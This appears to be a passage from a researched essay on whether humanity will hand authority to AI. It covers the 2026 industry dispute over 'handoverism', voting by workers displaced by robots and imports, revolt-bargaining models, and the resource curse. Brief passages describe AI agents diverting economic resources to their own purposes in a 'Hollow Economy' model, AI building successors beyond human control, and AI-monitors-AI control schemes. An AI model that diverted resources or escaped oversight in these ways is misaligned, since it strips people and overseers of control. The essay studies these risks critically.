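The two surveys cannot show that people changed their minds between 2021 and 2026. Americans were already sceptical in the earlier survey, and giving an AI some seats in a parliament is a much smaller step than letting one run the world, so someone could consistently support the first and reject the second. The 2026 answers make it hard to claim that the American public wants a handover. They are weaker evidence that it will not happen, because people who object to machines making major decisions may still let them make many small ones, which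 would be enough for Kaczynski's argument to hold.

### The dispute of November 2026

People who build AI have begun to argue about this openly. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He published a version the next month as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying the view is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. This distinction may matter less than Ball hoped, since engineers who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to design against it.

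On 25 November Mills reported a stronger version of the argument for the news site Axios. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, she wrote that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February he said of life-critical and safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over". The same month he said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research groups and giving orders to people, and described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in humans. He also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they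 made worse decisions.

Anthropic answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei rejected the accusation the same day. Castro reports his argument that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposed handing governance to AI but thought that letting it drive cars or design cancer drugs was often clearly desirable. He also said that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job disruption. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while doing nothing different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

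The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Castro noted that Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and suspected that much of the criticism attributed to "top AI executives" came from OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) writes that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

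Most of the remarks that Axios collected fit Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task, because driving a car is a task. Distributing an economy's resources is much closer to governing, although he offered it as a possibility rather than a recommendation. The report about Anthropic's employees relies on unnamed sources and does not say how many employees hold the view. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of people working on AI safety support a handover, but an opponent's estimate is not strong evidence.

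The executives' stated positions are also closer than the quarrel suggests. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", which is hard to tell apart from what Amodei wrote, and both men sell systems that take over more work every few months. Mowshowitz argues that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building it. The researcher Boaz Barak has sketched an alternative in which people stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but by Mowshowitz's account even Barak expects this to fail on the current path.

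### When people can take a decision back

The main objection to these fears is that delegation is ordinary and often liberating. Someone who cannot understand a legal letter can ask an AI what it means and then contest an eviction they would otherwise have accepted. Someone who lets software plan their journeys has more time for other things and can go back to using a map at any time. On this view, each handover is a choice, and people who regret it can reverse it.

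That is true as long as they have something to go back to. A hospital can stop using diagnostic software if it still employs doctors who can diagnose, or can buy a different system from another company. Once the skills are gone and every supplier relies on the same few models, the hospital's legal right to cancel the contract is of little use. Speed matters too. Castro reports Amodei's concern that AI which builds its own successors without enough supervision could advance faster than people can control or adapt to. If that happened, a yearly review would examine a system that had already been replaced.

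People also need some way to insist on a reversal if whoever runs the machines refuses. One way is to withdraw their labour, but *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that they would lose this option if AI worked the factories, drove the trucks and fought the wars. A government could then keep holding elections and ignore the results. If this is right, handing over work can make it harder to take back other things, even things nobody agreed to give up.

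Some people would deliberately make a handover permanent. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would prefer to let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and for humanity, provided people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right goals. The best reason for making this permanent is that people who can overrule a benevolent machine may misuse that power, for example to make themselves dictators. But people would have to be right about the machine the first time, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the machine was aligned.

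The objection from free choice also assumes that the people who delegate are the ones who live with the result. That is true of a patient who follows an AI's advice, but a laboratory that builds a system to run society is choosing for several billion people who have not been asked. Teslo describes an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable and agreed that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". He was not worried about people's anger because he lived in a bubble and would not meet them.

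Amodei answers that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and there is public demand for that. Gold (2026) reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* that half of the voters surveyed in a September poll said AI was moving too fast. A vote would make a handover more legitimate than a decision by a few companies would. But unlike ordinary legislation, which the next parliament can repeal, a permanent handover would bind everyone born after the vote.

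## How workers exposed to robots and imports voted, 1990s to 2020s

Unlike most of the English machine breakers, workers who lost out to industrial robots and cheap imports from the 1990s onwards could vote. Economists and political scientists have used election results and surveys to study how they voted. Most of this research finds that exposed places and people moved towards the nationalist right, typically by one to three percentage points. Studies of AI, which affects office workers more than factory workers, have so far produced conflicting results.

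Researchers estimate how exposed each place or person was to robots or imports, then check whether the more exposed ones voted differently from similar but less exposed ones. They do this because they cannot identify the workers a robot replaced and see how those workers voted.

### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. For each industry, they calculated how many robots American firms had added per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015. They then averaged these figures for each of 722 local labour markets, giving more weight to the industries that employed more people there. An area with many car plants therefore scores higher than one where most jobs are in farming and hospitals. They compared these scores with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between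 2012 and 2016 in 3,108 counties.

Places with many new robots also tended to be more rural and less educated, and might have swung to Trump anyway. The study controls for these differences and for race, age, dependence on manufacturing and competition from Chinese imports. It also uses an instrument, as the study of threshing machines did with heavy soil. The instrument predicts each area's exposure to robots from its industries in 1980, which recent local events could not have influenced. In the preferred estimate, Trump gained 1.309 percentage points for each additional robot per thousand workers.

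A comparison of two counties shows what this means:

1. A county at the 25th percentile, where exposure was lower than in three-quarters of counties, gained 0.33 robots per thousand workers. A county at the 75th percentile gained 0.99. The difference is 0.66.
2. Multiplying 0.66 by 1.309 gives 0.86. The more exposed county should therefore have swung towards Trump by an extra 0.86 percentage points.
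3. If 100,000 people in that county voted for one of the two main candidates, this is equivalent to about 860 of them switching from Hillary Clinton to Trump. The gap between the candidates changes by twice that number, or about 1,700 votes.

The margin of error is wide, from about 0.4 to 1.4 points. The average county swung towards the Republicans by 5.9 points, so even on the preferred estimate robots account for only a small part of the swing.

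But a small effect can decide a close election. Trump won Michigan by 10,704 votes, and Frey and colleagues calculate that he would have lost the state if exposure to robots had been just 10% lower. If exposure had been 75% lower, he would have lost Wisconsin too, but still become president. He would have lost Pennsylvania, and with it the presidency, only if exposure had been 95% lower, and then by a hundredth of a percentage point.

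The evidence that robots helped Trump in some places is much stronger than the evidence that he would have lost without them. Without the instrument, a comparison of counties within the same state gives an effect of 0.545 points per robot, less than half the preferred estimate. If the calculation is scaled down to that figure, Michigan is the only one of these states that changes hands. Frey and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that the campaign and the rest of the economy would have been the same without the robots.

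### Robots and the radical right in western Europe

European voters had more parties to choose from than American voters. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016, focusing on radical-right parties, which are nationalist and oppose immigration and often the European Union. They measured each region's exposure to robots much as the American study did. As an instrument, they used the pace at which the same industries adopted robots in other countries, which a region's own politics could hardly have affected.

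In a comparison of regions within the same country and election, a typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points. That is nearly a third of those parties' average share of 5.7%.

Anelli and colleagues also wanted to know which individual voters had shifted, which is harder to find out because a person's current job can hide their exposure to robots. If a robot replaces a car worker who then finds a job cleaning a restaurant, a researcher who looks only at current jobs will count that worker as safe from robots. They therefore used employment records from the early 1990s to estimate which jobs a person of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held before the robots arrived. They rated how easily machines could do those jobs and multiplied that rating by how fast the country was adopting robots.

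Among almost 100,000 survey respondents, a one-standard-deviation increase in this personal exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. The effect was only 1.3 points when jobs were rated by how much workers thought new technology threatened employment. The direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size depends a good deal on how one decides which jobs machines can do.

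A weakness of the method is that it uses education to predict exposure, and education also shapes people's views on immigration and tradition. When the researchers compared people of the same occupational class with similar values, the larger effect fell from 2.8 points to about 2.1. This comparison may understate the effect, since losing ground at work can change people's values. The published version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), found that the result also held after allowing for nativism (hostility to immigrants) and fear of losing status. A summary from Bocconi University, where all three work, puts the gap in radical-right support between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure at 3.5 points. Average support in the sample was around 5%, so the great majority of exposed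 people did not vote for the radical right.

### Imports from China

Import competition displaces workers without machines, which makes it a useful comparison with robots. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and many American factories closed. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) measured how exposed each local labour market was to growth in Chinese imports, based on the industries that employed people there. They isolated the part of that growth due to China's rising capacity to export rather than to changes in American demand.

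Between the presidential elections of 2000 and 2008, a county at the 75th percentile of import exposure moved 0.91 points further towards the Republicans than one at the 25th. The same calculation for 2000 to 2016 gives about 1 point. Both estimates are close to the 0.86 points for robots, but they only just reach a lenient standard of statistical significance.

The effect on Congress was larger. By 2016, a more exposed district was about 13 percentage points more likely than a less exposed one to elect a conservative Republican, even though the total Republican vote in congressional elections barely changed. Republicans gained votes in close races, while Democrats gained in races where the extra votes could not affect the result.

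The response to import competition differed greatly with a county's racial makeup. In counties with a non-Hispanic white majority, import competition helped conservative Republicans. In the remaining counties, it made a liberal Democrat about 21 percentage points more likely to win, almost entirely at the expense of moderate Democrats. The direction in which voters moved depended partly on which politicians they already saw as on their side. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way increases the risk of false results, and they describe their overall evidence as "strong though not definitive". They also cite a study by Che and colleagues of presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, in which exposure to Chinese trade seemed to hurt Republicans.

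Autor and colleagues calculated that halving the growth in Chinese imports would have given Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania to Clinton in 2016, the same states that robots are said to have decided. Both claims could be true, because the election was so close that many different things could each have changed the result. For the same reason, neither study shows what the election was mainly about.

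### Lost income and falling status

Lost income is the most obvious explanation for these votes. Anelli and colleagues found that people who were more exposed were less likely to have a permanent contract, more likely to say their household income was too low, and more afraid of losing their jobs.

The evidence is mixed on whether generous welfare payments prevent the political effects, as they should if money were the whole explanation. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) describes a European study by Halikiopoulou and Vlandas in which rising unemployment did not increase support for populists where benefits were high and the law protected jobs. But it quotes the political scientist Jane Gingrich, who found that such payments did less to reduce the political effects of automation than those of globalisation, because workers facing automation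 can lose status as well as income.

Thomas Kurer's research supports the idea that status matters. Using surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, he compared people who left routine jobs, such as clerical or assembly work, with those who kept them. According to Jacobs and colleagues, people who lost or left routine work leaned to the left if they voted, but were 6% to 15% more likely to abstain. Those who kept their routine jobs turned to the populist right. This resembles Germany in 1932, when the struggling self-employed moved further towards the Nazis than the unemployed did.

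The workers who stayed had reason to feel that their status was declining. In a British study by Kurer and Aina Gallego, only 3.4% of routine workers became unemployed, and nearly two-thirds remained in routine work throughout. Their occupations shrank mainly because employers hired fewer people. A clerk might keep her job and salary for twenty years while retiring colleagues were not replaced and her children were advised to do something else. Her experience would not show up in unemployment figures. This sense of displacement can affect many more people than lay-offs do.

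Status is hard to measure, and people who distrust modern society for other reasons may also report that it looks down on them. The 2021 result from Anelli and colleagues suggests that status is only part of the explanation, because exposure to robots still mattered among people who felt their status was equally threatened.

Factory closures hurt whole towns as well as the workers who lose their jobs, because house prices and tax revenue fall just as more people need public support. Autor and colleagues suggest that residents then compete harder for government spending and back the politicians they expect to favour their own group. This would explain why white and non-white areas moved apart politically. It may also explain why people with secure jobs in declining towns change their votes. But local decline cannot be the only reason votes changed, because the European results for individuals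 held up in comparisons of people within the same region.

### Why the left did not gain

Although workers in automatable jobs say they want more redistribution, exposure to robots in western Europe reduced support for the mainstream left. It also reduced support for the free-market right, made no clear difference to support for left-wing parties that favoured trade protection, and increased support for the protectionist right.

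Anelli and colleagues offer several reasons. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments had less money, so promises of compensation were less believable. Mainstream parties of the left and right had also moved closer together on welfare. Trade unions had traditionally connected factory workers to left-wing parties, and automation cut the number of workers in unionised plants. They do not test how much each reason contributed. The point about unions matters most for bargaining power, because it implies that automation can weaken the organisations through which workers might have demanded a share of the gains.

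### Blaming immigrants and trade

Displaced workers may also blame the wrong cause. They can see imported goods and foreign colleagues, but not a robot in a distant rival's factory or a job that an employer never advertised. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Nicole Wu which found that workers attribute their economic insecurity to trade and immigration rather than to automation, and that this sustains support for economic nationalism.

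Experiments have had similar results. In one by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, described in the 2019 robot study, participants deciding whom a company should lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. In another, by Di Tella and Rodrik, people responded to job losses by asking for protection from imports, even when told that technology or weak demand was the cause.

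Some people do recognize the part that machines play. In a 2014 survey of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work, 35% gave technology as a reason and 32% gave jobs going overseas. In 2017, 58% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Workers who blame trade are also sometimes right, since Chinese imports did close factories. But losing a job to a machine feels the same to a worker as losing it to imports, and only imports provide a foreign country to be angry at.

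### What experiments on automation found

Baobao Zhang found in survey experiments that giving people information about automation did not change their policy preferences. Antoniades and colleagues list her work among several studies that found no "rage against the machine", whether the machines were robots or AI. They add that when experiments ask people to imagine losing their jobs to AI, the wording can heavily influence the answers.

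These results can be reconciled with the election studies. Reading a paragraph about robots may affect people less than living through decades of decline in car manufacturing, as voters in Michigan had. People can also react to lower wages and empty shops without having any opinion about automation. If this is what happened, Zhang's null results are unsurprising, and voters were responding to the effects of machines rather than judging the machines.

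In their 2022 review of the field, Gallego and Kurer accept that routine workers disproportionately support populist parties, but consider the reasons much less well understood. They also point out that new technology creates many winners, who tend to support the status quo. An average effect on a region can hide the difference between winners and losers. In Britain, for example, Gallego and her colleagues found that educated workers in industries that adopted computers became more likely to vote Conservative.

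Nearly all of this evidence also comes from rich democracies in a period when most displaced people found other work, even if it was worse. We can infer little from it about how people would vote if there were no other work to find.

### Whether threatened graduates respond as factory workers did

For decades graduates were among those who gained from new technology, and they mostly supported mainstream parties, but AI could change this. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, used a survey of 27 countries that asked people whether a machine or AI was likely to replace them at work within five years. About a third said yes, and graduates were almost as worried as everyone else.

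Graduates who felt replaceable were about 3 points more likely to support the populist right than graduates who did not, after allowing for income, industry and other differences. This is close to the effects found for robots. Among people without degrees, feeling replaceable made no significant difference, which is odd given what the robot studies found. This may be because Knotz measured what people feared rather than what had happened to their jobs. People were also surveyed only once, so the link might arise because gloomy people are drawn both to populist parties and to pessimism about their jobs. The survey took place in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

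Two studies that measured AI exposure by occupation reached conflicting results. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* compared the tasks in each job with the capabilities described in AI patents, and found that exposed workers in 26 European countries were more likely to support the radical right. It links this to blaming migration and to lower trust in politics. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that exposed workers in western Europe were less likely to support the populist right, the left or redistribution, and more likely to support the mainstream right. It attributes this to many of them expecting AI to raise their productivity and therefore their pay.

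The disagreement may arise because "exposure" is ambiguous. An industrial robot usually replaces a worker at a task, but a lawyer whose job is highly exposed to AI could soon either lose that job or handle twice as many cases. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, argues that AI will produce winners and losers among people with the same level of education, rather than dividing graduates from everyone else. A study that groups these winners and losers together could find a shift in either direction, depending on which group was larger in its sample.

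In the United States, Antoniades and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections in places where AI was creating jobs. They used millions of job advertisements to measure AI's share of local labour demand. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised the Democratic vote by 3.4 percentage points, with a rise of about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. They attribute the increase both to moderate voters rewarding the party in power for a good local economy and to the new jobs attracting educated people who already leaned left.

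This result is about a boom rather than displacement. The Democrats held the presidency during those years, so the same boom might have helped the Republicans had they been in office. The effect is also surprisingly large for a step of about 0.1% of vacancies. Areas that hire AI specialists differ from others in many ways, and some of these differences may still inflate the estimate, although the study controls for several.

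Jacobs's 2026 survey suggests that people can expect AI to replace them and still think well of it. Managers and professionals who expected AI to take their jobs within ten years were less negative about its political impact than colleagues who did not. Perhaps the people who use AI most are both the most impressed by it and the most aware of what it can do. Clerical workers, the office workers whose position is most like that of the routine workers in Kurer's research, showed almost no such pattern. They may therefore be the first to respond to AI as those routine workers responded to earlier automation.

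Geography could also make graduates respond differently. Factory closures devastated whole towns, but Brookings finds that exposure to AI is greatest in big cities, where many office workers live. A laid-off analyst in a large city will probably live among people who are doing well, in a place where the radical right is weak. The contrast might make her feel worse about her own position, but she will share less of a grievance with her neighbours. Antoniades and colleagues mention evidence that young people may, if anything, be moving left in response to AI.

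So far, graduates who believe a machine will replace them appear to vote somewhat like factory workers, but those who merely work in exposed occupations do not consistently do so. None of these studies covers the US midterm elections of November 2026, and most of their data predate AI agents that can do long stretches of office work unaided.

### Votes that did not steer the technology

The voters in these studies helped to change who governed, and politicians noticed, but they had much less influence over the machines. Trump promised to bring back jobs in mining and manufacturing, many of which machines had taken over long before, but Frey and colleagues note that he "barely mentioned technology at all". In Europe, the nationalist programme sometimes included a tax on companies that adopted robots, but its main appeal was a general promise to protect workers and take back control of the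 country.

Protection from imports does not protect workers from automation. A tariff may persuade a company to make a part at home, but the new factory can use robots. Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job* quotes Anelli, Colantone and Stanig as writing that bringing production home may create jobs, "although primarily for workers whose skills are complementary to robots". Voters who wanted their old jobs back could therefore get the policy they had voted for without getting the jobs.

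Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less satisfied with how democracy worked in their country and less confident that they could influence politics. Those attitudes could damage democratic institutions by leading people to stop voting or to support a strongman.

Politicians are only partly to blame for the mismatch. Andrew Yang built his campaign for the 2020 presidential election around the threat of machines taking Americans' jobs, and he failed to attract broad support.

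## Whether people keep bargaining power when machines do the work

The voters who lost out to robots and imports still had bargaining power. Most of them found other work, and their governments needed people like them to pay taxes and serve as police officers and soldiers. If machines took over all of these roles, people would still have their legal rights, but it is less clear who would have a reason to respect those rights.

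Whether people keep bargaining power depends partly on why powerful people give anything up. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) that a rich elite may share power when poor people can threaten a revolution. The poor are most likely to threaten one when they would lose little by revolting, for example in a recession.

### When a revolt is worth its cost

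Acemoglu's (2026) lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, give a compact version of the theory. A rich elite governs a country in which the poor majority has no vote, and receives a share θ (theta) of national income. If the poor revolt, they always win and take everything, but the revolt permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of the economy. The poor can therefore have 1 − θ of the original income without a revolt, or 1 − μ after one. They gain from a revolt only if θ is greater than μ, and the elite can then prevent it by handing over about θ − μ of national income.

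Three invented cases show how this works:

| Share of the rich (θ) | Share a revolt destroys (μ) | What the poor get without a revolt | What they get after one | Transfer needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 60% | 50% | None |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% | 50% | 30% of national income |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 5% | 4% | None |

In this model, the poor are worst off when the rich take 95%, yet they get no transfer, because a revolt would leave them with even less. The rich make concessions only when the poor can believably threaten to revolt.

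The transfer equals θ − μ only if the poor could revolt at any time and taxes cost nothing to collect. In the full model, the poor can organise a revolt only now and then, and the elite pays nothing the rest of the time. The poor know this, so they demand more while they have the chance. If taxes still cost nothing, the elite has to hand over

(θ − μ) / (1 − β(1 − q))

whenever the threat appears. Here q is the probability that the poor can revolt in any given period, and β is how much they value income in the next period compared with income now. Suppose that θ is 0.80, μ is 0.50 and β is 0.9. If the poor can always revolt, the elite has to hand over 30% of national income. If they can revolt half the time, it has to hand over 55% whenever they can. If they can revolt only a quarter of the time, the figure is 92%, which is more than the rich have. No transfer would then be large enough to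 prevent a revolt. Acemoglu also considers an elite that keeps some of its promises because it fears the next revolt. This makes larger concessions possible, but the elite still cannot promise everything the poor might demand.

An elite in this position can offer the vote instead. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), explain that an elite that makes a concession during a war or a depression stays in power, so it can withdraw the concession once the danger has passed. The vote is harder to take back because it comes with new institutions and brings more people into politics. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 only partly fits this account, because the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

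*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), another formal model, similarly treats the welfare state as a way to make promises last. Its example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over. It also cites Aidt and Jensen, who found that between 1820 and 1938 European countries tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was higher. But Acemoglu lists other explanations, such as rivalry within the elite and a wish for better-educated workers, and says much research remains to be done. The threat of revolt was probably one of several causes of democracy.

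In *Crisis without Collapse*, the elite always concedes just enough to prevent a revolt. A country can therefore look peaceful either because the threat of revolt wins concessions or because the threat no longer exists. If people lost their ability to revolt, it might take years for anyone to notice.

### How automation could strengthen the threat and then remove it

Early automation would mostly change θ. Owners of machines would receive more of the national income, while soldiers, police officers and power station workers would still be human. A country could move from the first row of the table to the second, where people have the most to gain from a revolt and the elite has the most reason to pay them.

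Later automation could change μ. In the slides a revolt always succeeds, so the model needs a small extension to include robot armies. Suppose a successful revolt would still destroy half the economy, but machines guard the government so well that only 8% of revolts succeed, and failed rebels get nothing. On average, rebels can expect 8% of one half, or 4% of the original income. This is the same as a μ of 0.96, the third row of the table, and people would have lost their leverage at the same time as they became much poorer.

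The elite might stop making concessions well before that point, because it can also use force. In the second row, a transfer of 30% of national income costs the rich 37.5% of what they have. They would repress the poor instead if that cost them less. Repression is expensive partly because governments pay soldiers, and because people in prison or on strike produce nothing. Machines could reduce both costs. Acemoglu finds that inequality also makes repression more attractive, since a democracy would take more from the rich.

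People would therefore have the most leverage in a middle period, after machines had taken many jobs but before machines could keep order. During that period, a government might sincerely promise everyone a generous income, but a later government would not face the same pressure to keep paying. This is why some people want to own a share of the machines instead of being promised payments.

The middle period might be short or might never come. If armed robots and automated surveillance arrive before most people lose their jobs, the threat could disappear before many people have a reason to use it. The model also treats the elite as a single person who cares only about income, whereas real elites disagree with each other, have poorer relatives, and sometimes believe in democracy.

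Most people who bargain never threaten a revolution, because they can stop working instead. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* suggests that to have power, a group must be able to coordinate, and also to either use violence or withhold vital work. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were scattered and illiterate, so they could rarely coordinate to withhold it. People in an automated economy might have the opposite problem, since they could contact each other instantly but would have no vital work to withhold, even if they found new jobs as personal chefs or fitness instructors.

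One objection is that most workers in rich countries now work in services, yet those countries have not become dictatorships. The essay answers that truck drivers and dockworkers can still shut down an economy like France's, which is about 80% services, and that office workers benefit from their leverage. The author dislikes this answer because it is hard to disprove. If the answer is right, democracies could look healthy until machines took over the last physical jobs that the economy depends on.

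### What a state needs from its people

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other works without anyone intending it, because a state or an economy that depends on people's work cannot neglect them too badly. They think the second may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

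The state depends on people for money, among other things. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work. As a share of national income, it is

s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labour share and ε (epsilon) measures how far taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. If ε is 1, a labour share of 60% allows the government to collect up to 37.5% of national income. With a labour share of 10% it can collect about 9%, and with a labour share of 1% only about 1%.

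A government could replace this revenue by taxing AI companies, but it would lose a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their people largely because they needed taxes and military service from them. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and modern democracies emerged about two generations later.

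States also need people to use force on their behalf. A government that relies on human soldiers has to avoid harming their families and neighbours too much, and each soldier can refuse an order. In 1826 the soldiers who met the Lancashire weavers gave them sandwiches and rode away. A robot would refuse an order only if someone had designed it to, and a government that wanted obedience would have little reason to ask for that. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also expects that with robots, a country's military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population.

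New weapons have taken power from one group before. Carvalho gives the example of Japan's samurai, highly trained swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The samurai lost their place in society. The new army still needed the peasants, but an automated army would need very few people of any class.

Surveillance could take away most of people's bargaining power even earlier, while the state still needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government, and *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* describes a scenario in which an AI analyst watches each person. In Acemoglu's model, such surveillance would mean that people could organise a revolt less often. The Soviet Union depended on its workers, who were literate and could have paralysed the economy, but the essay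 argues that censorship and surveillance kept them from acting together.

### Losing influence while living well

Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the economy and to culture. Household spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, so companies mostly produce what people want to buy. But much of that spending comes from wages. If the money went instead to AI companies, or to AI systems that spent it themselves, companies would produce what those buyers wanted. The decline could begin before machines could do the work, because students and employers would stop investing in skills that they expected AI to replace.

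In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people might grow richer through shares or public payments while steadily losing influence over the economy. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can now reach larger audiences with better tools while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people would also struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses had outbid them for land and energy.

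Growth figures alone might not reveal whether AI agents are producing for people or diverting resources to their own purposes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the second case as a "Hollow Economy". In the model, the capital stock grows by output minus what people consume, what the agents divert and what wears out. If output rose from 100 to 130 while the amount diverted rose from 10 to 50, the economy would have grown by 30%, but the amount left for people and new equipment would have fallen from 90 to 80. The model also has a stable version, in which agents produce enough to cover their own costs and greatly increase what people consume. It does not establish which version is more likely.

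The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideologies have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, such an ideology could survive without human followers. People might also find it harder to agree on what to demand if machines supplied most of their news and much of their companionship.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state steps in to correct a bad economy, people can lose power to the state instead. If the government replaced lost wages with payments, people who used to fund the state would depend on it, and the state would gain power over them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI would gain more control over what they could read and hear.

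This is a good reason to ask who could stop a payment or change a rule, but it does not mean that every remedy will fail. Many citizens who receive state pensions still vote against the government. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms but do not estimate how strong they are, and some might turn out to be weak. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

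### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, base a similar warning on countries that live on natural resources. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people either because those people bring in money or because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, depends less on its people for money. The "intelligence curse" would arise when AI gave governments and companies the same independence. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger than the curse of oil, because AI could also replace officials and soldiers and would never run out.

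The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War and political upheaval also explain much of that poverty, so Congo is a poor test of what resource income does by itself.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report that both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were poor when long-serving autocrats took over. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept control of the oil money. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim by Irwin and colleagues that most citizens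 of Oman live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers perceive. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, which gave him a reason to win people over. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory well, but it is not very reassuring about AI, because automated police might remove a ruler's reason to win people over. Oman also shows that a state can provide for people who have little control over it, since Omanis gained schools and hospitals without gaining the power to replace their ruler.

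Norway, the usual counterexample, was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a large new source of income. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, notes more broadly that for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana. The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, is also an established democracy, and in that respect it resembles Norway more than Equatorial Guinea.

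But Norway still relies on its people to do the country's work and fund most of its government, so it does not show what happens when a state can do without them. By Drago and Laine's figures, only about 30% of its government revenue comes from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. They think the best an automated world could offer by default is a richer, more unequal and very static Norway. People there would live comfortably, but someone born without capital would have almost no chance of affecting the wider world.

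In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil supports dictatorship. Earlier studies had mostly compared oil-rich countries with others, which can mislead because the oil-rich ones might have been undemocratic for older reasons. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found that countries generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and that the effect on democracy may even have been slightly positive. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the oil profits until governments took control of the industry in the 1970s, and that oil did hinder democracy afterwards. Researchers still disagree. *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse* describes resource income as sometimes a blessing,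 sometimes a curse and sometimes neither.

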